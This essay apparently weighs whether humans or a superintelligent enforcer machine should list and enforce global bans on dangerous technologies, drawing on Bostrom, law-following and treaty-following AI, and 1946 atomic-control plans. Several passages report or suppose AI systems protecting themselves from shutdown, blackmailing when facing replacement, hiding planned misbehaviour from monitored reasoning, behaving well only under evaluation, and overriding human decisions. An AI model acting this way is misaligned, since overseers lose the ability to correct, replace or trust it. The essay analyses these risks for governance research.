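# Separating the Power to List Dangerous Technologies from the Power to Enforce Bans

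## What it means to list a technology and to enforce a ban

Some people who study catastrophic risk have considered building a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work, whose only job would be to stop anyone from developing a technology that could destroy civilisation. This machine, here called the Enforcer, would look for banned activity all over the world and stop it. A ban needs a list of banned technologies, and a natural suggestion is that people should keep that list. Some international body (the listing body) would decide which technologies are too dangerous, and the Enforcer would carry out the decision.

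No one seems to have worked out this division of labour in detail. Anyone who wants the whole argument has to assemble it from work on related problems.

### Why anyone would want a global enforcer

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. Any of these could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. One variety is very close to the Enforcer. It is a superintelligent machine, almost undetectable in daily life, that acts "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background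 conditions". The drawback is that nothing outside a singleton can correct it. A badly run state can lose ground to its neighbours, or its people can leave, but neither remedy works under a bad singleton. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might last for ever.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) later gave a reason to consider running that risk. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals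 from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". Suppose a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Any science student might then have worked out how to destroy a city, and among billions of people some would have done it. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

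The remedy he discusses combines extremely effective policing with strong global governance, and neither strictly requires a superintelligent machine. More important for the Enforcer, his argument supports only a capacity to suppress, very reliably, activities that a very large majority of people strongly condemn, and to settle the few international disputes in which failure would mean devastation. It doesn't support a world authority over anything else, which is why the idea of a *narrow* enforcer is appealing.

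Such an enforcer may need to act while a technology is being developed, rather than wait to catch the people who misuse it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group with an ordinary education could use to do catastrophic damage. Some of these might be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies exist. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the line of research that leads to it. Nielsen also expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such recipes. He offers both points as a judgement, without a detailed argument, and notes that people with different expert training have very different instincts about them.

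### A fixed task or a broad goal

A machine ordered to stop everything on a given list has to decide much less than one ordered to prevent the destruction of civilisation. The machine with the broader order has to decide for itself what threatens civilisation, and it might reasonably conclude that certain governments or ideas do.

The Enforcer does not fit neatly into either of two types of machine named in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the genie and the sovereign. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises a genie as a machine that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign as one that acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. The Enforcer has a command, as a genie does, but the command never finishes, and carrying it out means acting without supervision for decades. According to the guide, the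 line between the types is fine, and each could more or less emulate the others. The Enforcer's narrowness therefore depends on how much its command leaves to its judgement, not on whether it is called a genie.

Existing proposals and scenarios mostly assign the powers to list and to enforce without discussing who should hold them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence interferes only as much as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. It is an Enforcer with a list of one item, which its builders wrote once and nobody revises. In "1984", people run the surveillance state and also choose which AI research to ban. In "Benevolent Dictator", a machine runs society and enforces strict rules. The AI Nanny in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) has a mandate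 to prevent threatening technologies and must judge for itself which technologies are threatening. None of these has people revising a list year after year while a machine enforces it.

A list written once, like the one the Gatekeeper's builders wrote, probably fails for anything broader than a single item, though it would be the simplest solution. Nielsen points out that whether a technique is ruinous depends on the circumstances. A pathogen that would kill one population may do nothing to another that is immune, and it matters whether an effective missile shield arrives before or after the missiles. Somebody would therefore need the power to add and remove entries for as long as the ban lasts.

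### The four powers in a ban

"Humans list, the machine enforces" mentions two powers. A working ban contains at least four:

- **Proposing power** is the power to decide which technologies come before the listing body, and with what evidence.
- **Listing power** is the power to add a technology to the banned list or remove it.
- **Interpreting power** is the power to decide whether a particular activity falls under an entry on the list.
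- **Enforcing power** is the power to detect, stop or punish a listed activity.

Separating listing from enforcement leaves open who proposes technologies for the list and who interprets the bans. In practice, both tasks would probably end up with the machine that enforces the bans, since it collects the most information and has to determine whether a ban applies to a case before it can act.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) divides the training of AI systems on written principles into rule creation, rule application and enforcement, and compares these stages with legislation, adjudication and the execution of the law. It argues that technical work has concentrated on enforcement and neglected the ambiguity that enters earlier. The scheme has no separate stage for proposing what to ban. A ban on unknown technologies needs one,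 because the listing body may never have heard of a technology it ought to ban, whereas a legislature usually knows about the conduct it bans, such as theft.

### One invented case

A chemist working on self-assembling water filters might discover how to make microscopic machines that copy themselves. If released by accident, the machines might keep copying themselves until they had consumed much of the living world, a scenario that writers on nanotechnology call "grey goo". Nielsen thinks some easily made form of grey goo is plausible and would be hard to defend against except by pre-empting its development. He adds that something similar has happened on Earth at least twice, at the origin of life and when early organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

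To propose a listing, somebody has to notice the danger and bring it to the listing body. This could be the chemist, a government or a standing panel of scientists. It could also be the Enforcer, which watches every laboratory and might see that two harmless-looking papers add up to the method before any human has read both. Whoever proposes the listing must know that the machines would work outside the laboratory, how fast they would spread and whether any defence exists. Experts can get such things badly wrong. Bostrom recounts that before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

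A human proposer also faces the dilemma that Bostrom draws from the story of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and wanted his colleagues to keep quiet about it. Few people will take the chemist's warning seriously unless she explains the method, but explaining it spreads the knowledge she wants to contain. The Enforcer could keep the secret more easily, but then the listing body would have to take a great deal on trust. Whoever holds the power to propose can also keep a technology from coming to a vote, however dangerous it is, by not proposing it.

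**Listing.** The listing body, which might be a conference of states, a small council or a panel of judges, now has to decide. Its members must understand the danger well enough to weigh it against the benefits a ban would give up, but they need not be able to repeat the chemistry. In this case, the same method might give poor countries cheap clean water. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that helpful and dangerous techniques are so closely related that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". How much clean water to give up for how much safety depends on what people value, which chemistry cannot settle. The chance that the machines escape is a question of fact, and to judge it the members depend on whoever brought them the evidence. They could end up with formal authority (the recognised right to decide) without real authority (effective control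 over what is decided).

They may also have to act quickly. Bostrom warns that for some discoveries, the time between first seeing the danger clearly and needing protection in place could be as short as hours or days, while international negotiations can take decades. Suppose the listing body does manage to act, and bans "microscopic machines able to copy themselves from materials found in the open environment".

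**Interpreting.** A second laboratory makes particles for cleaning drinking water. They copy themselves only when fed an ingredient that the laboratory supplies and that does not occur in nature. The entry does not literally cover them, but it might if read according to its purpose, because a skilled student could perhaps remove the need for the ingredient within a few weeks. A court, the listing body, a technical office under that body, or the Enforcer could rule on this. Whoever rules must know how the particles work, how easily someone could alter them, and what the listing body was trying to prevent.

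He and colleagues have some evidence on how language models handle this kind of question. They gave five open models 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models, and asked each to judge whether replies in real chat conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85 per cent. The researchers also checked which reading the models followed when not told how to interpret a rule, in cases where a narrow and a broad reading gave opposite verdicts. The models leaned towards broad readings overall. For the rule "minimize existential risks for humanity", which is about as close as a chat model's rule comes to the Enforcer's task, they followed the broad reading every time.

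These models were small and judged everyday chat, and a superintelligent machine might never disagree with itself. Its rulings would then be consistent, but they might still not match what the listing body meant. The result is better evidence about the rules, whose wording left a large share of cases open. Instructions on how to read a rule, modelled on the methods judges use, generally reduced the disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the instructions helped.

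Whether the Enforcer reads entries broadly or narrowly matters for the water laboratory. An Enforcer that reads them broadly will extend the ban to particles nobody voted on, then perhaps to research on the synthetic ingredient, then to the training of students who could do without it. Each step is small and arguable, but after enough of them the Enforcer is banning much more than the written list covers, and is in effect using its power to interpret the list to add to it.

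**Enforcing.** If the ruling goes against the laboratory, the Enforcer must know where the particles are, whether the staff have hidden any, and how to shut the work down without releasing what the laboratory is meant to contain. National police or international inspectors could hold this power in principle. The argument for giving it to a superintelligent machine is that missing one laboratory may be enough for disaster. Enforcing a ban, like drafting the list, requires knowledge of the danger. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) observe in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that nobody can create or enforce a ban on advanced AI without understanding the risk.

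One party can interpret a ban and another enforce it, at least when there is time. Bostrom sketches a surveillance state in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Algorithms flag suspicious activity, a human officer reviews the recording and decides what to do, and the police or a drone carry out the decision. The officer rules only on the cases the algorithms select, and even this review takes minutes. If the water laboratory were going to remove its particles' need for the synthetic ingredient tonight, a machine that stopped the work would apply an interpretation of the entry before any court could rule on it.

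One possible view is that people should decide which technologies to list and the machine should only enforce the bans, because what counts as too dangerous depends partly on what people are willing to give up. Another is that the body that knows most should hold both powers, because a less informed body will ban the wrong technologies or ban the right ones too late. A third is that the powers would not be separate in practice, because people who rely on the machine for proposals and evidence would end up approving whatever it proposed.

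## The case for human listing and machine enforcement

Four arguments support having people write the list and a machine enforce it. Most of them were originally about governments or ordinary AI agents, so applying them to the Enforcer is a reconstruction.

### Judging in one's own cause

James Madison wrote in 1787, in the tenth of the *Federalist* essays defending the proposed US constitution, that no man may judge his own case, because his interest would bias him. In the forty-seventh essay he argued that anyone who makes the laws, carries them out and judges breaches of them has a tyrant's power, even if elected. He accepted that the branches could share in each other's work, provided that nobody held the whole power of two of them.

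An Enforcer that also kept the list would decide the scope of its own job. This conflict of interest is sharpest over technologies that threaten the Enforcer itself. Tools for inspecting it, switching it off or building a replacement could all endanger a world that had come to depend on it, so there would be a case for listing them. But people would have no other way to correct it. Anything built to prevent disasters has a reason to protect its ability to prevent them, so the Enforcer could wrongly list these tools even without ambition or malice.

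Administrative law applies the principle less strictly than the maxim suggests. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an official who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help to decide it. The rule exempts the heads of an agency, who can vote to open a case and later rule on it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a medical board does not necessarily deny a doctor a fair hearing by both investigating and judging him. Agencies also commonly write the rules they enforce. This body of law is therefore a better argument for barring the Enforcer from interpreting the list than for barring it from writing the list, and the case against letting it write the list rests on Madison.

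Madison also doubted that written limits would hold by themselves. He called them "parchment barriers" in Federalist 48, and in Federalist 51 he proposed giving each branch the means and the motive to resist the others. A panel of diplomats has few means to resist a superintelligent machine, so a lasting separation will have to come mostly from how people build the machine.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It argues that agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should be designed to refuse illegal orders. It quotes Madison's remark that angels would need no government, and suggests that agents built to obey the law would be a little more angelic than many people and would need less policing.

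### Weighing benefits and freedoms

Better data may not settle whether to ban a technology, because people can agree about how dangerous it is and still disagree about the ban. Suppose every member of the listing body accepts the same invented figures for the self-copying water filters. The filters save 300,000 lives a year, but each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they cause an accident that kills a billion people. Accidents would therefore kill an expected 100,000 people a year, so a member who wants to minimise expected deaths will allow the filters. Another member may think that losing a billion people at once, and perhaps civilisation with them, is far worse than losing the same number over many centuries, and will vote for a ban. A third may refuse to let a machine search every workshop in the world, whatever the figures.

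Lawyers who work on autonomous weapons face a similar difficulty. International humanitarian law forbids attacks that would do too much harm to civilians for the military advantage they bring. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the view that nobody can calculate military advantage in the abstract.

If facts cannot settle how to weigh these things, the decision depends on somebody's values. O'Keefe and colleagues argue in their 2025 article that the law is a more legitimate source of values for AI systems than the companies that build them. Their example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after its developers had tried to make its pictures more varied. Many people concluded that the company's employees had built their own politics into the product.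 O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law is morally imperfect, but argue that in a republic it is a more legitimate source than any other single one. An Enforcer that kept its own list would also have to weigh clean water against safety, and it would probably have learned how to do so from the company that trained it.

This argument shows that people should supply the values, but not that they must vote on every technology, since a machine could in principle ask them about their priorities and work out the rest. A list written by people can also still leave some value judgements to the Enforcer. If the listing body banned "unreasonably risky research", the Enforcer would have to decide which risks were unreasonable. The argument therefore favours concrete entries, which leave less for the Enforcer to judge.

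### The consent of those a ban binds

States traditionally make international law by agreeing to it, and Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) note in *Treaty-Following AI* that state consent remains central to most theories of international law. They conclude that a treaty has, at first sight, a better claim to direct AI systems than a code written by a company, a campaigning organisation or a single state, but they concede that states outside a treaty may think it unjust. Consent probably has practical value too, because a government that has accepted an entry on the list and can argue for its removal has less reason to hide its laboratories or attack the Enforcer.

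A treaty binds only the states that join it, but the Enforcer has to act everywhere. If it leaves alone the states that haven't joined, dangerous projects will move there, and if it acts in those states, it imposes the ban on people whose governments never agreed to it. States could agree in advance to a listing procedure, and so to entries they later vote against, but this wouldn't bind a state that rejects the procedure. The problem is smaller if the list contains only what Bostrom's argument would cover, activities that nearly everyone condemns, and it grows with every entry on which reasonable governments disagree.

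### A limit that outsiders can check

A machine ordered to keep civilisation safe can justify almost any action, and outsiders have no text to check the justification against. With a list, the Enforcer would have to name the entry it was enforcing whenever it closed a laboratory, and inspectors could compare that entry with what they found in the building. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues gives some reasons why law suits this kind of checking. Law comes from a few recognised sources, is usually more precise than moral principles, and has established ways of settling disputes about what it means.

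How much outsiders could check depends on how the listing body writes the entries. Inspectors can test for a named substance. They would find it harder to apply a general-purpose criterion, which bans things according to their intended use, because a test cannot show what someone intends to do with a substance. Some entries might have to be secret, since naming a technology can help people find it. Only a few trusted inspectors could then do the checking, and everyone else would have to rely on them.

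Checking also catches some failures better than others. The staff of a lawful laboratory would complain if the Enforcer shut it, but outsiders might not find out if the Enforcer ignored a listed project, perhaps one run by its own builders. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the same unevenness in possible treaties on AI. A state that is owed regular transfers of technology will soon notice if they stop, but if a government breaks a ban on automating AI research inside its own networks, the breach might stay hidden much longer.

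A list that a machine enforces without exception also has to be better written than most laws. According to the workshop report, people often resent perfect enforcement even of rules they approve of, such as traffic laws. Fully automated monitoring of data-protection law could likewise lead to more aggressive enforcement than legislators ever expected. A listing body used to ordinary policing might ban a broad class of research and trust officials to leave the harmless cases alone, which the Enforcer might not do.

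### How a machine might follow a treaty

Treaty-following AI is the most detailed existing proposal for machines that carry out rules agreed by states. States first agree on a treaty that sets out what their AI agents may not do, and commit to deploying only agents built to follow it. The treaty could have the usual definitions, obligations and annexes of controlled items, but in far more detail, because AI agents can read very long texts quickly. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine separate rules for individual military bases or data centres, and rules that take effect only if some future technology appears.

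The agents then do what their governments tell them unless that would breach the treaty. Suppose such a treaty contains the ban on self-copying machines, and a health ministry asks its research agent to make the water laboratory's particles cheaper. Before it starts, the agent writes out its reasoning, as many current models do. It checks whether the treaty might forbid the goal or any likely way of reaching it, and notices that the cheapest design would omit the synthetic ingredient. It finds the relevant entry and considers the plausible readings. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and then rank the readings. Finally, it estimates how likely the design is to breach the treaty and compares the estimate with a level of legal risk that the states have declared acceptable. If the risk is too high, it refuses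 and may suggest another design; otherwise it goes ahead.

Doing all this before every action would take too much computing time. The proposal therefore lets agents rely on a rough sense of when a legal question arises, much as people do, or reuse the stored reasoning of other agents that have faced similar cases.

An agent of this kind polices itself, whereas the Enforcer would police everyone else. Maas and Olasunkanmi come closest to the Enforcer when they briefly suggest that a treaty might require each state to run separate treaty-following agents to monitor and police the other AI agents on its territory. Whether a machine polices itself or others matters when it is unsure. A research agent in doubt can refuse to act, usually with little harm. If the Enforcer does nothing, it might let a catastrophe happen, and if it acts, it might destroy years of lawful work. The workshop report finds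 the same problem in autonomous weapons, which may kill civilians if their rules are too permissive and leave allied soldiers exposed if their rules are too cautious. No setting of "acceptable legal risk" avoids both dangers, and choosing a setting is a value judgement, which the listing body should make if the argument for human listing is right.

### Who settles what an entry means

Maas and Olasunkanmi offer two ways of dealing with disputed meanings, which states could combine. The first is to let each agent interpret the treaty under the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The agent would consider the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, along with the parties' later agreements and practice. Its interpretation would guide its own conduct but bind no one else. The second is for the states to set up a human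 court or arbitral body, whose rulings the agents would consult. This body could rule on incidents after they happened, or decide hypothetical cases beforehand to give the agents a set of decisions from which to extrapolate.

An Enforcer that interpreted the list by itself could in effect add to it, as in the water laboratory case. The instruction to consider a treaty's purpose increases this risk, because the purpose of a list of civilisation-ending technologies is to prevent the end of civilisation, which is the broad mandate the list was supposed to replace.

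Following the letter of the list does not solve the problem. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that an agent that aims at the letter of the law will look for the nearest course of action that the wording doesn't block. An agent that aims at the spirit of the law has to judge what the rules are for, which brings back the problem of giving it the right values. Human legal systems face the same choice, but they have courts to make it case by case.

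Letting the machine interpret the treaty would also invite tampering, because under the Vienna rules what states do in applying a treaty is evidence of its meaning, and someone could forge that evidence. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. A government that wanted a narrow reading of some entry could similarly publish false reports of how other states had applied it. Authenticated records would help, as would a tribunal whose rulings came from one known source.

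Law-following AI, on which the treaty proposal builds, faces the problem of disputed meanings in domestic law. It covers a much wider set of rules, including central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and would place legal duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. Under the treaty scheme, the duties stay with the states, and the text works only as an engineering limit on the agents. For unclear cases, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent act on its prediction of what a court would decide, but the agent must leave its own influence out of the prediction. An agent that could bribe a judge or hide evidence might correctly predict a favourable ruling, but that would not make its conduct any more lawful. The Enforcer would need a similar restriction. Otherwise it could treat an action as permitted because it knew it could persuade the listing body to approve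 it afterwards.

Their article also raises a danger that separation would create. If one district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, people would put great pressure on that judge, and even an honest judge's eccentric opinions would take effect everywhere at once. A listing body would face the same problem, since anyone who wanted to use the Enforcer against a rival country's industry would only need to capture a majority of the body's members. Separation stops the Enforcer from writing its own orders, but another safeguard is needed to prevent the listing body from misusing the Enforcer.

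### Whether the Enforcer would obey the list

All four arguments depend on the machine enforcing the list and doing nothing more. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe guardian, even one with a limited task, would require solving most of the problems of making a superintelligent machine safe at all. Goertzel, whose AI Nanny is such a guardian, disagrees and thinks building one is the easier task.

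Each view seems right about a different part of the job. The builders of an Enforcer avoid one very hard problem, because they don't have to specify what a good future looks like. They still have to make the machine understand an entry as its authors meant it, keep to that understanding as it becomes more capable, and stop enforcing an entry when the listing body removes it. A short list doesn't make any of this much easier. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection looks stronger, because the remaining problems are the ones that could make a failure permanent. But it isn't a reason to give the machine both powers, since a machine that kept its own list would still have to be safe, and its builders would also have to get its judgement of what to ban right.

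O'Keefe and colleagues, who advocate law-following AI, acknowledge that AI agents may not follow the law by default, because nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably keep to any set of constraints. This matters more for machines than for officials, because the threat of prison or disgrace may deter an official from breaking the law but may not deter a machine.

Being able to read a rule is different from being disposed to obey it. Machines can already read rules well. Maas and Olasunkanmi report an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a prestigious international law contest for students. The judges gave them average to superior marks, with some near-perfect scores. A superintelligent machine would presumably read a list better than any lawyer, but that would not make it obey. It could also make disobedience harder to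 detect, because a very skilled legal reasoner can find a respectable argument for almost anything.

The machine's written reasoning might not expose it. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, whose experiments Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, asked language models about customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. Further questioning showed that they had instead searched the general literature and drawn on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations. In other experiments, researchers penalised models for openly planning misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to leave the plans out.

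In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reject the treaty-following scheme on technical grounds. They argue that a language model that checks its own actions by writing about the law is producing text that sounds legal, and that its developers are merely hoping the text ends in a refusal. They call this advanced prompt engineering and would rely on limits outside the model, such as restrictions on which systems it can reach.

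The stronger part of this criticism is that nobody has shown that a language model would always refuse when it should. The claim that language models only predict text and never deliberate matters less, because a machine that always refused when it should would be satisfactory however it did so. But the proposed remedy, restricting the machine's access, suits the Enforcer badly. A bank can deny its software access to customers' accounts, but the Enforcer needs to enter laboratories to do its job. Once it can enter every laboratory, access rules can't limit it to acting against listed projects.

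Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could test the agents until everyone was satisfied with their readings, even if nobody could confirm how the agents reached them. Hernandez Delgado argues that this may not be enough, because some models can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour to pass. An agent might therefore learn to look lawful under observation and act otherwise when oversight weakened. She calls this "performative compliance" and proposes legal benchmarks to catch it, along with monitoring and restrictions after deployment. The problem is particularly severe for the Enforcer, because its most important behaviour is what it does once nobody can stop it, and no test can safely reproduce that situation.

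Some evidence suggests that AI models may violate a prohibition that blocks their goal. Hernandez Delgado cites 2025 experiments by Anthropic in which capable AI agents resorted to deception and blackmail without being instructed to, and often overrode explicit prohibitions. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that agents in such tests blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement by an updated version, or when a change in their company's direction changed their original goal.

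These tests show a kind of failure that would defeat the division of powers, though they were deliberate tests and don't measure how often models would ignore a prohibition in ordinary use. An Enforcer would sometimes find a project that looked catastrophic but was not on the list. It would have to report the project and wait for the listing body to decide. If it overrode that requirement to prevent the catastrophe, it would have taken over the power to list.

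## The case for giving both powers to the best-informed body

A listing body that understands technology less well than the Enforcer may ban the wrong things, or reach the right decision too late. American officials faced a similar problem in 1946 when proposing who should control atomic energy. Their advisers concluded that an agency could police the most dangerous work only if it also did that work.

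### Why policing alone looked hopeless

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and, as chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Two months later, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a system in which nations would promise not to build atomic bombs but keep their own atomic industries, while international inspectors looked for cheating. They and most other people had started with that idea.

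The consultants' technical objection was that making atomic power and making material for a bomb involve the same work for much of the process. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to know as much as the people running the plant. An agency that only inspected would learn of new science late, and it could hardly search for a type of factory it had never heard of.

The consultants thought the human difficulties were worse. By one estimate, guarding a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The work would be mostly auditing and looking for bad faith, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want it. Every inspection would also imply that the host country might be lying, which would cause political trouble at home and abroad.

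*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an alternative, an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material. It would license safer activities to nations and companies. Good scientists would join because the work was interesting, and would learn what others were doing by working alongside them. Cheating would also be easier to spot. Because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a danger signal, whatever its owners intended to do with the ore.

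Part of this argument doesn't apply to the Enforcer. A machine doesn't need interesting work to stay in the job, and a superintelligent one would know more than the people it watched. But if people control the list, the listing body is the one that lacks knowledge. A conference of diplomats that does no research would hear of new science late, as the inspectors would have, and would be slow to list it.

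### Deciding which work was dangerous

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon from it. Mining uranium therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is only the first step toward a bomb. So did enriching uranium, running reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives.

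Safe activities included using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contains a substance that makes it hard to use in a bomb. Large power stations burning denatured fuel were a marginal case. The consultants classed them as safe under some supervision, because a country that diverted the fuel from one might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

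*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that the line between safe and dangerous would not stay fixed. Better bomb designs, for instance, might one day make denatured fuel usable. The consultants thought that no agency deserved confidence unless it was qualified to keep re-examining the line. They therefore recommended that the Authority, the agency meant to prevent atomic bombs, should also do research on them. They reasoned that only the "best informed agency" could tell where danger began, and that if some other material turned out to be usable in a bomb, the Authority should be the first to know.

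They were some of the best-informed people in the world on their subject. They were right that the science would advance, but they did not always foresee how. They wrote that people might well never learn to reproduce the conditions in which the sun fuses light atoms. In 1952 the United States did so for an instant in a hydrogen bomb test. The mistake would have done little harm to their plan, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and so needs uranium.

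The Authority would also have had less discretion than a body that lists dangerous technologies of every kind. Governments had already decided that they wanted to prevent atomic war, and the consultants' definition made danger mostly a question of physics. The Authority would in effect have interpreted a list with one entry, and it is much easier to justify letting experts do that than letting them choose the entries.

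### Who could move the line

Even so, the consultants did not give the Authority the final say on every activity. They expected governments to negotiate a charter that named the clearly dangerous activities and the clearly safe ones. The difficult problems were how to classify the activities in between, and how to reclassify an activity when new knowledge moved the line between dangerous and safe. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, some of these decisions might need the approval of individual nations, some might go only to a UN organ such as the Security Council, and the Authority might make others by itself. The consultants left later negotiators to determine which decisions required which kind of approval.

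The proposal did include some checks. A UN organ would oversee the Authority, much as US congressional committees oversee government agencies by controlling their budgets and investigating them. Nations and companies would keep as much of the field as safety allowed, partly so that experts outside the Authority could correct its "bureaucratic inbreeding".

The Authority would have had no real army either, at most a token UN guard. The consultants wanted to spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would warn other countries at least a year before the country had enough bombs to affect a war. The consultants meant this to protect against an aggressor, but it would also have protected the world against the Authority, because governments could always have taken the plants back.

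### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet objection

In June 1946 the US representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed a tougher version of the scheme to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the central argument almost unchanged. The Authority would have the sole right to study atomic explosives, because only the best-informed agency could determine which activities were dangerous. Baruch wanted a way to revise the line between dangerous and non-dangerous activities as discoveries were made, but did not specify who would approve a revision. He also expected the Authority's expertise to give it, in addition to its legal powers, "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge".

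His main addition was swift and certain punishment for countries that broke the agreement, with no veto for the five permanent members of the Security Council. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the delegates. Yet by his own estimate, a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, and one that seized an Authority plant might need twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. These estimates support punishing a known violation quickly, but they give much less reason to rush the decision on whether a new process was dangerous, which could usually have waited for a vote.

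The Soviet Union objected to who would hold the votes. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the Baruch Plan on 24 July 1946, according to a later retelling, Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). The Authority would not have answered to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It would have decided by majority vote, and the United States clearly had the majority. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan's main principles anyway, by ten votes to none with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which rather supported Gromyko's point (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The following March, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he argued that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's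 internal affairs.

A better voting rule might not have saved the Baruch Plan, which never came into force. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone signed a treaty, while Baruch offered to give them up only once a control system was working. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable.

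The objection was still a good one, because the "best-informed agency" would have known rather little at first. In its letter accompanying the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee explained that the United States could release its knowledge in stages. The Authority would not need to learn how to build a bomb until the last stage, when it was ready to take over research on explosives. Until then, the US government would have been the best-informed body. Anyone who proposes to give power to whoever knows most should therefore ask where the knowledge comes from. The Enforcer's knowledge would come at first from the company or state that built the machine.

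### The AI Nanny

Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny would give both powers to a machine. He thinks government regulators are too slow and unsophisticated to keep up with technology, while causing great destruction takes less and less money, education and intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested giving up only selected dangerous technologies, but conceded that the hardest question was how finely to draw the distinctions. Goertzel doubts that people can answer it without some kind of AI Nanny.

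The Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a very large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include the following:

- a strong inhibition against changing its goals, and another against changing its own intelligence rapidly
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
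- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food and housing
- a mandate to stop people from developing any technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose, if they knew about the action in advance
- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals.

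None of these goals specifies which technologies to ban, so the Nanny has the power to list technologies as well as to enforce bans. It would ban any technology that threatened its other goals, which is a much broader test than whether the technology could destroy civilisation. It would probably ban a cheap way of hiding from surveillance, since it needs to see what people are building, and it would certainly ban a device for switching the Nanny off.

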